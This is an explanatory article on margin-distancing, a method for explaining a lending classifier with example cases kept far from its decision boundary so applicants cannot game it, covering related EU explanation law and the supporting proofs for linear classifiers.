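# Margin-distancing: explaining a classifier with points kept far from its decision boundary

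## Why would an explanation avoid points near the decision boundary?

Margin-distancing explains an automated classifier by example. An organisation shows people a set of cases with its model's decisions on them, but withholds the cases that the model decided only narrowly. Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang proposed the method in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (2022) because people want to know how a model judges them, but the organisation fears that they will use the knowledge to cheat. A related practice applies to counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Researchers often place counterfactuals some distance past the point where the decision flips, because advice that only just works today may fail next month.

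### Scores, boundaries and distances

A lender might use a classifier to decide on loan applications. The classifier is a function that takes some facts about an applicant (the features) and returns one of a fixed set of labels, here "accept" or "reject". Many classifiers choose the label by first computing a number called the margin score. The lender accepts the applicant if the score is zero or above and rejects them if it is negative. The score's absolute value measures how far the applicant is from getting the other label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes.

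Suppose the lender looks at two features only, yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of euros, and computes

score = 3 × income − 4 × debt − 2.

If we plot income against debt, the decision boundary is the straight line on which this score equals zero. An applicant who earns €20,000 and owes €15,000 scores 6 − 6 − 2 = −2, so the lender turns her down. Her straight-line distance from the boundary is the size of her score divided by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5. That gives 0.4 plot units, or €4,000. The nearest point on the boundary is an income of €22,400 with a debt of €11,800.

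Now double all three numbers in the formula. Every applicant gets the same decision as before and the boundary has not moved, but her score is now −4. Divide the original numbers by five instead and her score becomes −0.4, which matches the distance. So for a linear model the margin score is proportional to geometric distance, and equals it only if the weight vector has length one. A rule such as "release nothing with a score below 0.5" therefore means little until someone has fixed the scale. (The distance depends on a choice of units too: measure income by the month and a different point on the line may be the nearest.)

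In a nonlinear model, the score isn't even proportional to the distance from the boundary. For neural networks, Yan and Zhang use the predicted probability of the favourable label minus one half. An applicant with a score of 0.4, or a 90% probability, could be far from the boundary, or she could be in a region where the probability drops so steeply that a little more debt would flip the decision.

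### Representative examples and counterfactuals

An example-based explanation consists of representative inputs with the labels the model gives them. For the lender, these could be anonymised profiles of past applicants, both successful and unsuccessful. Yan and Zhang focus on this kind of explanation, partly because an earlier study with human participants found it to be among the most intuitive.

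Two existing methods are used to choose the profiles. The k-medoid method picks a fixed number k of real profiles so that the total distance from every profile in the data to its nearest pick is as small as possible. Each pick represents the cluster of applicants around it. MMD-critic, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2016, picks profiles that as a group resemble the whole data set as closely as possible, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of the difference between two samples. It can also add "criticisms", which are profiles from regions that the main picks represent badly. Both methods aim to pick representative profiles and neither avoids the decision boundary, so if many applicants are near the boundary, some of the released profiles probably will be too.

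A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of one person's input to which the model gives the label she wants. The rejected applicant above has several. She would have been approved with a debt of €10,000 and her income unchanged, or with an income of about €26,700 and her debt unchanged. If both features may change, the closest counterfactual is the point at €22,400 and €11,800. By default, methods that look for the smallest change that flips the label end up at the boundary or just past it, since going further would make the change larger.

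### What a point near the boundary gives away

Suppose the lender releases two profiles with an income of €20,000: one that it accepted with a debt of €9,900, and one that it rejected with a debt of €10,100. Anybody with the same income now knows the cutoff to within €200. A man who earns €20,000 and owes €12,000, and who could hide up to €3,000 of that debt from the lender's checks, can hide €2,100 and be sure of acceptance. The literature calls this kind of misreporting, where someone misstates their features to get a favourable label, gaming.

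If the closest released profiles instead have debts of €6,000 (accepted) and €14,000 (rejected), he knows only that the cutoff lies between those two amounts. The lowest debt he can report without being caught is €9,000. Reporting it would get him accepted, but he cannot tell, so he has to weigh the chance of success against the trouble of lying. He still learns something true about the lender from the profiles, for instance that it accepts a debt of €6,000 at his income.

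The lender needs to create this doubt only near the boundary because, as Yan and Zhang point out, those are the only people for whom a small lie can flip the decision. How much ambiguity is enough depends on what people believe and how much risk they accept, which the next section models formally. A single closest counterfactual removes the doubt, because it is a point at the boundary. Yan and Zhang therefore exclude counterfactuals altogether, and call releasing them a "non-starter" where an organisation has to prevent gaming.

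### Why good advice stops working

The other reason for keeping a distance is that a small change in the model or in the applicant's finances can undo advice based on a point near the boundary. The woman who owes €15,000 learns that a debt of €10,000 would have got her the loan, and she spends a year paying off the difference. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model on newer data, and the constant in the formula changes from −2 to −2.2. At €10,000 her score is now −0.2, so the lender rejects her again; she would have needed to reduce her debt to €9,500. Even if the model stays the same, an unexpected bill could leave her owing €10,200, which gives a score of −0.08 and another rejection.

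If the lender had told her to aim for €9,000, she would have got the loan in either case. This is a robust counterfactual, meaning one chosen to keep the wanted label under a stated range of changes to the model or the input. Some methods also supply a certificate, which is a proof that the label will hold under those changes. But she has to find an extra €1,000, which is wasted if neither the model nor the input changes.

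Margin-distancing and robust counterfactuals both put a gap between the explanation and the boundary, but they protect different people. Margin-distancing protects the lender against applicants who misreport, and it leaves applicants with a vaguer picture of the model. A robust counterfactual protects the applicant if the lender retrains the model or if she narrowly misses her target. Doing one does not accomplish the other, and may work against it. "Get your debt down to €9,000" is sounder advice for an honest borrower than "€10,000", but it also gives a dishonest borrower a more dependable figure to report, because the lie will still work after the next retraining. Similarly, a set of profiles far from the boundary is hard to game, but it gives a rejected applicant little idea of how much she would need to change.

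### An older worry: strategic classification

Computer scientists were studying gaming before anyone proposed filtering explanations. Podimata's (2025) review, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, traces the problem of "strategic classification" to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. They model it as a game in which the decision-maker moves first by announcing a rule. Each person sees the rule, then changes their features in whatever way brings the most benefit after subtracting the cost of the change. The decision-maker sees only the altered features and wants a rule that is accurate despite these changes.

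In the lender's case, suppose again that everyone can hide up to €3,000 of debt. If the lender announces a cutoff of €10,000 for people who earn €20,000, people who owe up to €13,000 will pass. A lender that anticipates this can announce a cutoff of €7,000 instead. If everyone hides the full €3,000, exactly the people it wanted will pass. But the lender will then reject an applicant who honestly reports €8,000 of debt, even though it wanted her as a customer.

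Hardt and his co-authors showed that a decision-maker can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule if the cost of a change has a simple form (the cost of the final profile minus the cost of the original one). For general costs, they proved that learning such a rule can be impossible. These results assume that people know the rule completely. As Podimata remarks, that is a useful worst case but far from the truth in practice. Several later papers give people only partial knowledge, but no single way of modelling it has become standard. In one of these papers, Yan and Zhang keep the lender's rule fixed and ask how much of it the lender can safely reveal.

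They also keep a simplification from the older work by treating every change people make in response to a model as gaming. The woman who pays off €5,000 and the man who conceals €2,100 both report less debt to the lender, but only she has become a better risk. Podimata's review describes distinguishing gaming from improvement as one of the main challenges of the field. The distinction matters for margin-distancing because withholding a profile that would have helped the man lie also withholds information that might have helped the woman plan.

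### Why the lender cannot simply stay silent

Explanations may help people to cheat, but withholding them offers less protection than one might expect, because outsiders can try to rebuild a hidden model from its answers (model extraction). Yan and Zhang note that some government agencies are still reluctant to reveal details of their algorithms, and people have pushed back. Civil-interest groups in the Netherlands filed freedom-of-information requests. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to try to reverse-engineer the scoring of SCHUFA, a large credit bureau.

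In the European Union, giving no explanation is also legally risky. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person significantly affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

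It seems doubtful that a rejected borrower could get much out of Article 86 today. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* still gives. But it depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and in July 2026 the EU's "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 while leaving Article 86 unchanged. A private lender's system that is in service before the December date will stay outside the Act until its design changes significantly. Even later, Article 86 will apply only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that it may therefore remain secondary to the older right in the General Data Protection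 Regulation (GDPR).

That older right is in force, and the Court of Justice gave it considerable weight in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it provided suggested that her credit was very good.

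The Court held that a person in her position has a genuine right to an explanation of how the system used her data to reach its result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. National law also may not let companies refuse as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. A company that claims secrecy must submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then balances the interests case by case. The Court did not discuss gaming, so a lender that wants to withhold details to prevent it would presumably have to rely on trade secrecy or the rights of others.

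The Court of Justice suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Yan and Zhang rule out. The Court did not ask for the smallest such variation, so an answer that doesn't give the exact cutoff may be acceptable. But the Court tied the right to an explanation to a person's ability to contest the decision, and someone who wants to argue that the lender misjudged her would rather know how narrowly she failed than get a target well past the cutoff to aim for next year. A few other people's profiles, all far from the boundary, would probably not be enough on their own, since they do not show her how the lender used her data.

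## How does margin-distancing choose which examples to release?

Margin-distancing filters the output of an ordinary explanation method. The lender first runs k-medoid or MMD-critic to get a set of representative profiles. It then computes each profile's margin score, drops every profile whose score is α or less in absolute value, and publishes the rest with their labels. It does not replace the dropped profiles, so raising α can only shrink the published set.

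Applying the filter is easy, but choosing α is hard. Yan and Zhang choose it by modelling what an applicant could infer from the published profiles and checking whether that would make lying worthwhile.

### What an applicant can infer

The applicant in this model is well informed. They know the model class H, which is the set of models that the lender might be using. In the earlier loan example, this would mean knowing that the score is a weighted sum of income and debt plus a constant, but not knowing the three numbers. The applicant goes through the class and rules out every model that gives any published profile the wrong label. The models that remain form the version space:

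H_C = {h in H : h(x) = h\*(x) for every released example x}

Here h\* is the lender's actual model. It is always in the version space, because the lender publishes true labels. If the lender withholds a profile, the version space stays the same or grows.

The applicant also needs some idea of how likely each remaining model is. Yan and Zhang assume that everyone has the same prior, a probability distribution over H that describes what people believed before seeing any examples. After seeing the examples, people set the probability of every excluded model to zero and scale up the rest so that they sum to one. They learn only from the labels and conclude nothing from which profiles are missing, although the selection rule can itself reveal information. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) uses the same kind of applicant and suggests that the shared prior could come from the organisation's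 past use of its classifier. The lender has to know the prior too, which seems a lot to ask. Yan and Zhang mostly assume it is uniform.

An applicant whose true profile is x, and who is thinking of reporting x′ instead, can now work out what the lie would gain:

π(x, x′) = Pr(h(x′) = accept) − Pr(h(x) = accept)

Both probabilities are over the models in the version space. The man in the earlier example owes €12,000 and knows only that the cutoff at his income lies between €6,000 and €14,000. Suppose he considers every cutoff in that range equally likely. If he is honest, he gets the loan only if the cutoff is €12,000 or more, which has a probability of 2,000/8,000, or 25%. If he reports €9,000, the lowest figure he can get away with, his chance is 5,000/8,000, or 62.5%. Lying therefore raises his probability of getting the loan by 0.375.

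He lies only if the gain exceeds a risk threshold κ. Yan and Zhang take this idea from Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, and use κ to cover both the cost of lying and the person's attitude to risk. For somebody who weighs only expected amounts of money, κ is the cost of the lie divided by the value of the loan. If the loan is worth €2,000 to the man and he puts the trouble and danger of lying at €500, his κ is 0.25 and he lies. A more timid man with a κ of 0.4 reports his real debt. The model uses one κ for everybody, so a lender whose applicants differ in their attitude to risk would have to set it for the boldest ones it wants to deter.

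The model also needs the manipulation radius r. If people could report anything, everyone would copy an accepted profile and no choice of α would help. Yan and Zhang therefore assume that a false report is less than r from the truth, on the grounds that larger lies aren't worth telling.

### Which lies the lender has to prevent

Only lies that flip a decision harm the lender. If the real cutoff is €10,000 and a man who owes €13,500 reports €10,600, he thinks he has improved his chances, but the model rejects him either way. The lies that matter are moves across boundary pairs, which are pairs of inputs that lie within the manipulation radius of each other and get different labels from the true model:

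M_r = {(x, x′) : ‖x − x′‖ < r and h\*(x) ≠ h\*(x′)}

Boundary certainty is the largest gain that an applicant would see in any such move:

Π(α) = the maximum of π(x, x′) over all pairs (x, x′) in M_r

Π(α) depends on α because α determines the released examples, which determine the version space. Since Π(α) is a maximum, keeping it at or below κ ensures that even the applicant with the most to gain doesn't think it worthwhile to tell a lie that would change the decision. But it also means a single unusual pair can force the lender to withhold more examples.

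The lender could set α very high and publish almost nothing, so Yan and Zhang add a second goal of being as transparent as possible. The lender then looks for the smallest α for which Π(α) ≤ κ. Transparency here means the number of examples left after the filter. It does not measure whether people understand the model better or whether the remaining profiles differ much from one another.

### A worked example with one feature

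Suppose the lender looks at a single credit rating between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone at or above a cutoff. The true cutoff is 0.5, and applicants can inflate their rating by up to r = 0.05. Before seeing any examples, they have a uniform prior, meaning they consider every cutoff from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Let x⁻ be the highest rating among the released rejections and x⁺ the lowest among the released acceptances. The cutoff must lie between them, and the applicant has no reason to favour any part of that gap. A lie that moves a rating from x up to x′ helps only if the cutoff lies between the two. For an applicant inside the gap, the gain is therefore the part of the move that falls within the gap, divided by the width of the gap:

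π(x, x′) = (min{x′, x⁺} − x) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

The minimum is there because a rating of x⁺ already guarantees acceptance, so exaggerating further gains nothing.

If the nearest released examples are at 0.45 and 0.55, an applicant with a rating of 0.48 estimates his chance of approval at 0.03/0.10 = 30% if he is honest. If he reports 0.53 instead, his chance rises to 0.08/0.10 = 80%, a gain of 50 percentage points. If the lender withholds more examples, so that the nearest are at 0.3 and 0.7, his chance is 0.18/0.40 = 45% if he is honest and 0.23/0.40 = 57.5% if he lies, a gain of only 12.5 percentage points.

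Any other move of the same length inside the gap gains just as much. So as long as the gap is at least as wide as r, boundary certainty is r divided by the width of the gap. (Strictly, it only approaches this value, since a lie has to be shorter than r.) If the gap is narrower than r, somebody can jump from a rating that they know fails to one that they know passes, and boundary certainty is 1. For any κ below 1, the lender's condition is therefore

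r / (x⁺ − x⁻) ≤ κ, which is the same as x⁺ − x⁻ ≥ r/κ.

The unlabelled gap must be at least r/κ wide. For a borrower who can hide r = €3,000 and has a κ of 0.25, that is €12,000. If the lender published an acceptance at €4,000 and a rejection at €16,000, the borrower would gain exactly 0.25 from lying and would stay honest.

To turn the width of the gap into a value of α, take the margin score to be the rating minus 0.5, and suppose that the full set of examples covers the range from 0 to 1 densely and evenly. Dropping everything with a score of α or less then leaves a gap of 2α, so the smallest sufficient α is r/(2κ). With r = 0.05, this gives:

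| Risk threshold κ | Gap needed | Threshold α | Examples left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 | none |

The problem has no solution when κ is below 0.05, because even if the lender publishes nothing, a lie of length 0.05 has a 5% chance of crossing a cutoff that could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Yan and Zhang leave open how a lender could tell in advance whether any α will work for more complicated models.

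Even if few people are close enough to the boundary to cross it with a lie, the lender may have to withhold most of its examples. In an appendix, Yan and Zhang consider the objection that margin-distancing might remove most of the examples, and answer that they expect only a small fraction of people to be that close. The fraction is small in this example, where only ratings between 0.45 and 0.55 qualify, a tenth of the range. But the table casts some doubt on their answer, because the lender has to withhold half of the range when κ is 0.1. Whenever κ is below one half, the gap the lender needs is wider than the region where lies can succeed.

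Counting examples is also a poor measure of what applicants learn. Someone who knows that the model is a single cutoff gets everything from the two profiles at the edges of the gap. The lender could publish a thousand more profiles beyond them, and by this definition it would be far more transparent, but the version space would be exactly the same. (People who don't know the model class would presumably learn something from the extra profiles, but the model contains no such people.)

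### Estimating boundary certainty for other models

With more features or a more complicated model, Π(α) generally has no formula. Yan and Zhang estimate it by sampling models from the version space according to the applicant's updated beliefs. For each boundary pair, the lender takes the share of sampled models that accept x′ minus the share that accept x. The largest difference is the estimate of Π(α). The lender can list the boundary pairs because it knows its own model. For a linear model whose weight vector has length one, it can skip every profile whose margin score exceeds r in absolute value, since no permitted lie from there reaches the boundary.

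The number of models the lender has to draw depends on how varied the model class is. A modest sample would be enough for one profile, but the lender takes a maximum over many pairs, possibly infinitely many, and one bad overestimate could spoil the result. The sample therefore has to be accurate for every profile at once.

The usual measure of variety is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of labels. The cutoff models above have a VC dimension of 1, because a single rating can get either label, but no cutoff accepts the lower of two ratings and rejects the higher.

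The lender samples models to estimate what share of them accept each input, so it needs the same measure with models and inputs swapped. This swap gives the dual class, in which each input x is a function that takes a model h and returns the label h(x). Kleer and Simon (2021), in *Primal and Dual Combinatorial Dimensions*, describe this as transposing a table with a row for each model, a column for each input and a label in each cell. The VC dimension of the dual class is the largest number of models for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. For cutoffs this is also 1 (Hu, Jayant and colleagues, 2026, *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*), because any input that passes the stricter of two cutoffs also passes the looser one.

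Writing H\* for the dual class, the lender needs a number of draws of the order of

(VC(H\*) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

to estimate the gain for every boundary pair to within 2ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Yan and Zhang then give an accuracy of 4ε for Π(α) itself. In fact 2ε is enough, because if no number in a collection moves by more than 2ε, the largest one cannot either. A careful lender would subtract this error from κ and look for an estimate below the result.

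The bound is useful only if the dual dimension is finite, and a 1983 theorem by Patrick Assouad guarantees this whenever the ordinary VC dimension is finite. In the form that Kleer and Simon give, the dual dimension is at most 2^(VC(H)+1) − 1. This limit can still be large: a VC dimension of 10 allows a dual dimension of up to 2,047. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) notes that the two dimensions are of the same order for linear classifiers. A linear score multiplies weights by features, so the two can swap roles. The number of draws therefore grows only in proportion to the number of features.

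For very flexible models, the dual dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension. Hu and colleagues give the example of a class containing every possible labelling of M inputs. Its VC dimension is M, but its dual dimension is only log₂ M, rounded down, because t models can produce all 2^t combinations of labels only if there are at least 2^t inputs. So a lender that checks only the boundary pairs within a list of 1,000 real profiles has a dual dimension of at most 9, whatever model it uses. For a list of that size, a textbook calculation with Hoeffding's inequality gives about 13,000 draws to get every acceptance share within 0.02, and so every gain within 0.04, with 95% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

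How hard it is to make 13,000 draws depends on the model. Each released example limits a linear model's weights to one side of a plane, so the version space is a polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat sides), which existing algorithms can sample efficiently. For neural networks, Yan and Zhang know of no algorithm that provably samples the version space uniformly. They instead train networks on the released examples from different random starting points, so each draw takes a lot of compute. It is also unclear whether these networks follow the same distribution as the applicant's beliefs, and the bound applies only if they do.

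### Searching for the smallest α

The lender can now test any given α, and with a full set of 1,000 profiles it needs to test at most 1,001 values, because the published set changes only when α passes an example's margin score. In their experiments, Yan and Zhang instead search over the percentage of examples removed. They rank the accepted and rejected profiles separately by margin score and remove the same percentage from each group, starting with those closest to the boundary. They do this because the scores in the two groups have different distributions, so with a single α, a lender might lose nearly all of its rejected profiles and hardly any accepted ones.

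Testing all 1,001 sets would require estimating Π(α) 1,001 times, each time with a fresh sample of models. Binary search needs about ten estimates. The lender first tests the middle value of α. If Π(α) is at most κ there, the lender searches the lower half for a smaller α. Otherwise, it searches the upper half. It repeats this until one value is left.

Each step throws away half of the candidates without testing them, and this is justified only if Π(α) never rises as α rises. Suppose κ is 0.2 and boundary certainty takes these values:

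| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π(α) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The search starts at α = 0.4, where boundary certainty is 0.24. This is above κ, so the search discards 0.4 and every smaller value, including 0.3, which would have been the best choice. It ends at 0.5, which is safe because the search tested it, but the lender has withheld more examples than necessary. It would be a worse mistake to raise α from 0.3, which works, to 0.4 for extra safety, because boundary certainty would then be above κ.

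This cannot happen in the one-feature example, because r divided by the gap always shrinks as the gap widens. In general, though, withholding another example can increase the gain from lying, depending on how the models it adds to the version space label the boundary pair. Suppose the version space contains ten equally likely models, of which two reject x and accept x′, while the other eight give both the same label. The gain from lying is 0.2. The lender then withholds one more profile, and ten more models become possible. If six of these reject x and accept x′, the gain rises to 8/20, or 0.4, even though the applicant knows less about the model as a whole.

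Yan and Zhang prove that Π(α) never rises with α for one family of linear classifiers under a uniform prior, and they construct other cases where it does. A lender that cannot rely on such a proof can start with the full set and drop profiles one at a time, lowest score first, until the estimate of Π(α) is at or below κ. Apart from sampling error, this finds the smallest sufficient α even if Π(α) sometimes rises, but it requires a new estimate after each drop.

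## What has been proved for linear classifiers?

Binary search is safe in the one idealised setting where Yan and Zhang prove that boundary certainty never rises with α. They also derive an exact formula for boundary certainty in that setting, so a lender there wouldn't need to sample models. The formula also shows how much the lender must give up for protection, which is a lot when there are more than a few features.

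### The setting

The classifier is linear and its boundary passes through the origin. It has a weight vector w of length one and accepts an input x if the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ (each feature times its weight, added up) is zero or more. To put the earlier loan formula, 3 × income − 4 × debt − 2, in this form, we drop the −2 so that the boundary passes through the origin, and divide by five so that the weight vector has length one. This gives a simpler classifier, 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt, which accepts anyone whose debt is at most three quarters of their income.

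The inputs are all the points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, where d is the number of features. With two features, this is a circle of radius one. Yan and Zhang think of it as a normalised data set with profiles of "all kinds", which they consider reasonable for a general population. Scaling every profile to length one loses information, because a person who earns €20,000 and owes €10,000 becomes the same point as a person who earns and owes twice as much. The full sphere also contains negative incomes and debts, so a lender would have to measure each feature from its average.

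Applicants have a uniform prior over all weight vectors, so before seeing any examples they consider every direction equally likely. This is an odd belief for a loan applicant, since it means they think debt is as likely to help their application as to hurt it.

Finally, the lender publishes the label of every point on the sphere whose margin score |⟨w\*, x⟩| exceeds α, not just a few representative profiles. Here w\* is the true weight vector and 0 ≤ α < 1.

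Angles are easier to work with than distances on a sphere. Since w\* and x both have length one, the margin score is the sine of the angle between x and the boundary, so the lender publishes every point at an angle of more than φ = arcsin α from the boundary. A lie of straight-line length r moves a person through an angle of ψ = 2 arcsin(r/2). The examples below use r = 0.2, a tenth of the sphere's diameter, so ψ is about 0.2003 radians, or 11.5 degrees.

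### Lemma 1: the models that remain possible

According to Lemma 1, the version space consists of exactly those weight vectors that lie within the angle φ of the true one:

H_C = {w : ⟨w, w\*⟩ ≥ √(1 − α²)}

Geometrically, this is a cap on the sphere of weight vectors, centred on w\*.

To see why, take a candidate w at an angle β from w\*. Its boundary is the true boundary tilted by β, so the two models disagree only about inputs in the wedge between their boundaries. Every input in the wedge is within β of the true boundary. If β is at most φ, the whole wedge lies in the band that the lender withholds, and w agrees with every published label. If β is greater than φ, part of the wedge lies outside the band, so the lender has published at least one input that w labels wrongly, and the applicant can rule w out.

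In symbols, suppose the true model accepts x, and x lies at an angle η from the true boundary. Then

⟨w, x⟩ ≥ sin η cos β − cos η sin β = sin(η − β).

If η is greater than β, the right-hand side is positive, so w accepts x too. For each η, the two sides are equal for the input that leans directly away from w. If β is greater than φ, we can choose η between φ and β, and w then rejects a published acceptance. The same argument with the signs reversed covers published rejections.

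For the lender with weights (0.6, −0.8), an α of 0.5 gives φ = 30°. An applicant who has seen every published label knows the weight vector to within 30° either way, so they know that the highest acceptable debt is between 12% and 234% of income.

### Theorem 1: an exact formula for boundary certainty

Boundary certainty Π(α) is the most that any label-flipping lie appears to gain. The best lie, as we will see, goes straight across the boundary, from a true profile x at an angle ψ/2 on the rejected side to a report x′ at ψ/2 on the accepted side. (Strictly, as before, applicants can only approach this pair.)

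Let θ be the angle between w\* and the projection of a model w in the cap onto the plane containing w\*, x and x′. Whether w accepts x and x′ depends only on θ. The model w accepts x′ if θ is at least −ψ/2, and it accepts x if θ is at least ψ/2. Lying therefore helps under exactly those models with θ between −ψ/2 and ψ/2, and the gain from lying is the fraction of the cap that these models make up.

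To compute the share, we need to know how many models cast a shadow at each angle. With three or more features, the shadow of a random weight vector has a density proportional to (1 − ρ²)^(d/2 − 2) at a distance ρ from the centre. The model belongs to the cap if ρ cos θ is at least cos φ, so ρ runs from cos φ/cos θ to 1. Integrating ρ(1 − ρ²)^(d/2 − 2) over this range gives, up to a constant factor,

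F(θ) = (1 − cos²φ / cos²θ)^(d/2 − 1).

With two features there is nothing to project. All angles in the cap are equally likely, and F is simply 1. In both cases, the two halves of the cap are symmetric, which gives Theorem 1:

Π(α) = ∫₀^(ψ/2) F(θ) dθ / ∫₀^φ F(θ) dθ if ψ ≤ 2φ, and Π(α) = 1 otherwise.

No other lie gives a larger gain. By symmetry, the share of models that accept an input depends only on the angle between that input and w\*. The gain from any lie is therefore the share of shadows that fall in some interval of θ. The lie moves the person through an angle of at most ψ, so the interval is no longer than ψ. F is highest at θ = 0 and falls off equally on both sides, so an interval of that length contains the most shadows when it is centred on zero.

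With two features, the formula reduces to ψ/(2φ). This is the earlier one-feature result, r divided by a gap of 2α, with angles in place of distances. With four features, the integrals also have a simple form:

Π(α) = (ψ/2 − cos²φ tan(ψ/2)) / (φ − sin φ cos φ)

### Theorem 2: withholding more never raises certainty

In this setting, Π(α) never rises with α, and it falls strictly once α reaches sin(ψ/2), which is r/2.

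The proof cuts the cap into slices. Let t = ⟨w, w\*⟩ be the height of a model in the cap, which runs from 1 at the very top, where w = w\*, down to cos φ at the rim. Let s(t) be the share of models at height t under which the best lie pays. These are the models whose sideways coordinate (at right angles to w\*, in the plane of the lie) is at most t tan(ψ/2) in size. Since w has length one, no model at that height can have a sideways coordinate larger than √(1 − t²). The share therefore depends on the ratio

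t tan(ψ/2) / √(1 − t²),

which increases with t. Close to the top of the cap the ratio exceeds 1, so s(t) is 1 and the lie pays under every model. Further down, s(t) shrinks.

Boundary certainty is the average of s(t) over the cap, weighted by slice size. When the lender raises α, the rim moves down and the cap gains slices at the bottom. In each new slice, s(t) is no higher than in any slice the cap already had, so the average cannot rise.

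The last step is a general fact about ratios of integrals. *Generalized fraction rules for monotonicity with higher antiderivatives and derivatives* (2022) calls it the Gromov theorem, and *Sharp bounds for cumulative distribution functions* (2015) calls it the "monotone L'Hôpital rule".

The published proof takes the same approach but contains a misprint. It limits the sideways coordinate to t tan ψ, when the correct limit is t tan(ψ/2). The theorem still holds, because the ratio increases with t whatever positive number multiplies t. But computing boundary certainty from the printed expression gives a badly wrong answer. With four features, r = 0.2 and α = 0.5, replacing ψ/2 by ψ gives 0.53, whereas Theorem 1 gives 0.27. The printed integral also needs to stop at √(1 − t²), because near the top of the cap it otherwise counts models that don't exist. The density used in the proof exists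 only for three or more features, so the two-feature case needs a separate argument. In that case, ψ/(2φ) clearly falls as φ grows. Yan and Zhang posted the preprint in February 2022 and have not revised it since.

### What protection costs

To see what the lender gives up, we also need the share of the sphere that it still publishes. By symmetry, the margin score u has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random point on the sphere. *Joint Source-Channel Coding of Gaussian Sources over Block Erasure Channels* (2026) gives its density, which is proportional to (1 − u²)^((d − 3)/2). The published share is the integral of this density over |u| > α. *Width Laws and Spectral Geometry* (2026) shows that the squared coordinates follow a Dirichlet distribution, so each one follows a beta distribution, and most statistics software can compute the share directly.

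The following numbers are calculated from Theorem 1 and this density, with r = 0.2. "Certainty" means boundary certainty, and "published" means the share of all inputs whose labels the lender still reveals.

| α | Certainty, 2 features | Published | Certainty, 4 features | Published | Certainty, 10 features | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 | 87% | 1.00 | 77% |
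| 0.25 | 0.40 | 84% | 0.56 | 69% | 0.79 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.27 | 39% | 0.42 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 29% | 0.11 | 4% | 0.15 | 0.02% |

For the same α, each additional feature makes applicants more certain about the boundary and reduces the share of inputs the lender can publish. If κ is 0.25 and there are two features, the lender needs an α of about 0.39 and can publish 74% of all inputs. With four features, it needs about 0.54 and can publish 35%. With ten, it needs about 0.73 and can publish roughly 1%.

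The first row shows that a small α can give no protection. Boundary certainty stays at 1 until α exceeds r/2, as it does in the one-feature example while the gap is narrower than r. At α = 0.1, the lender already withholds 6% of inputs with two features and 23% with ten, without lowering boundary certainty. A lender that chooses a small α as a precaution, without first estimating r, may therefore give up transparency and gain no protection.

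Π(α) also has a limit as α approaches 1. φ approaches a right angle, cos φ goes to zero, and F becomes flat, so Theorem 1 gives a limit of (ψ/2)/(π/2), or ψ/π, for any number of features. Π(α) falls towards this value but stays above it for every α below 1. For r = 0.2 the limit is about 0.064, so if applicants will lie for a gain of 5 percentage points, no α below 1 deters them. In this setting, a lender can therefore tell in advance whether a suitable α exists by checking whether κ is greater than ψ/π.

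If a lender publishes nothing, certainty falls to zero, well below the floor. An applicant with a uniform prior and no examples thinks every possible report has a 50% chance of acceptance, so lying gains them nothing. Publishing just one profile, the clearest acceptance w\*, rules out half of all models and raises certainty to ψ/π, because applicants learn from it which direction is "good". Real borrowers already know that lenders prefer less debt, so publishing nothing seems unlikely to protect a real lender this well.

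### Theorem 3: many features

Theorem 3 has two parts, and only the first is reassuring. The first part shows that if α is at least 1 − 1/(8d), then Π(α) is at most 9ψ, however many features there are. So if only small lies are possible, certainty is also small.

The proof rests on F being nearly flat at such a high α. Here cos²φ is at most 1/(4d), which is small enough to offset the exponent d/2 − 1 in F. As a result, F falls by at most a factor of e (about 2.72) between θ = 0 and θ = π/6. The top integral in Theorem 1 is at most ψ/2 times F(0), and the bottom one is at least π/6 times F(0)/e. Dividing gives

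Π(α) ≤ 3eψ/π ≈ 2.6ψ.

Yan and Zhang get 9 because they use a looser version of the last step that also covers somewhat smaller values of α. At r = 0.2, 9ψ is 1.8, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The tighter constant gives 0.52, and the exact value with ten features is about 0.09.

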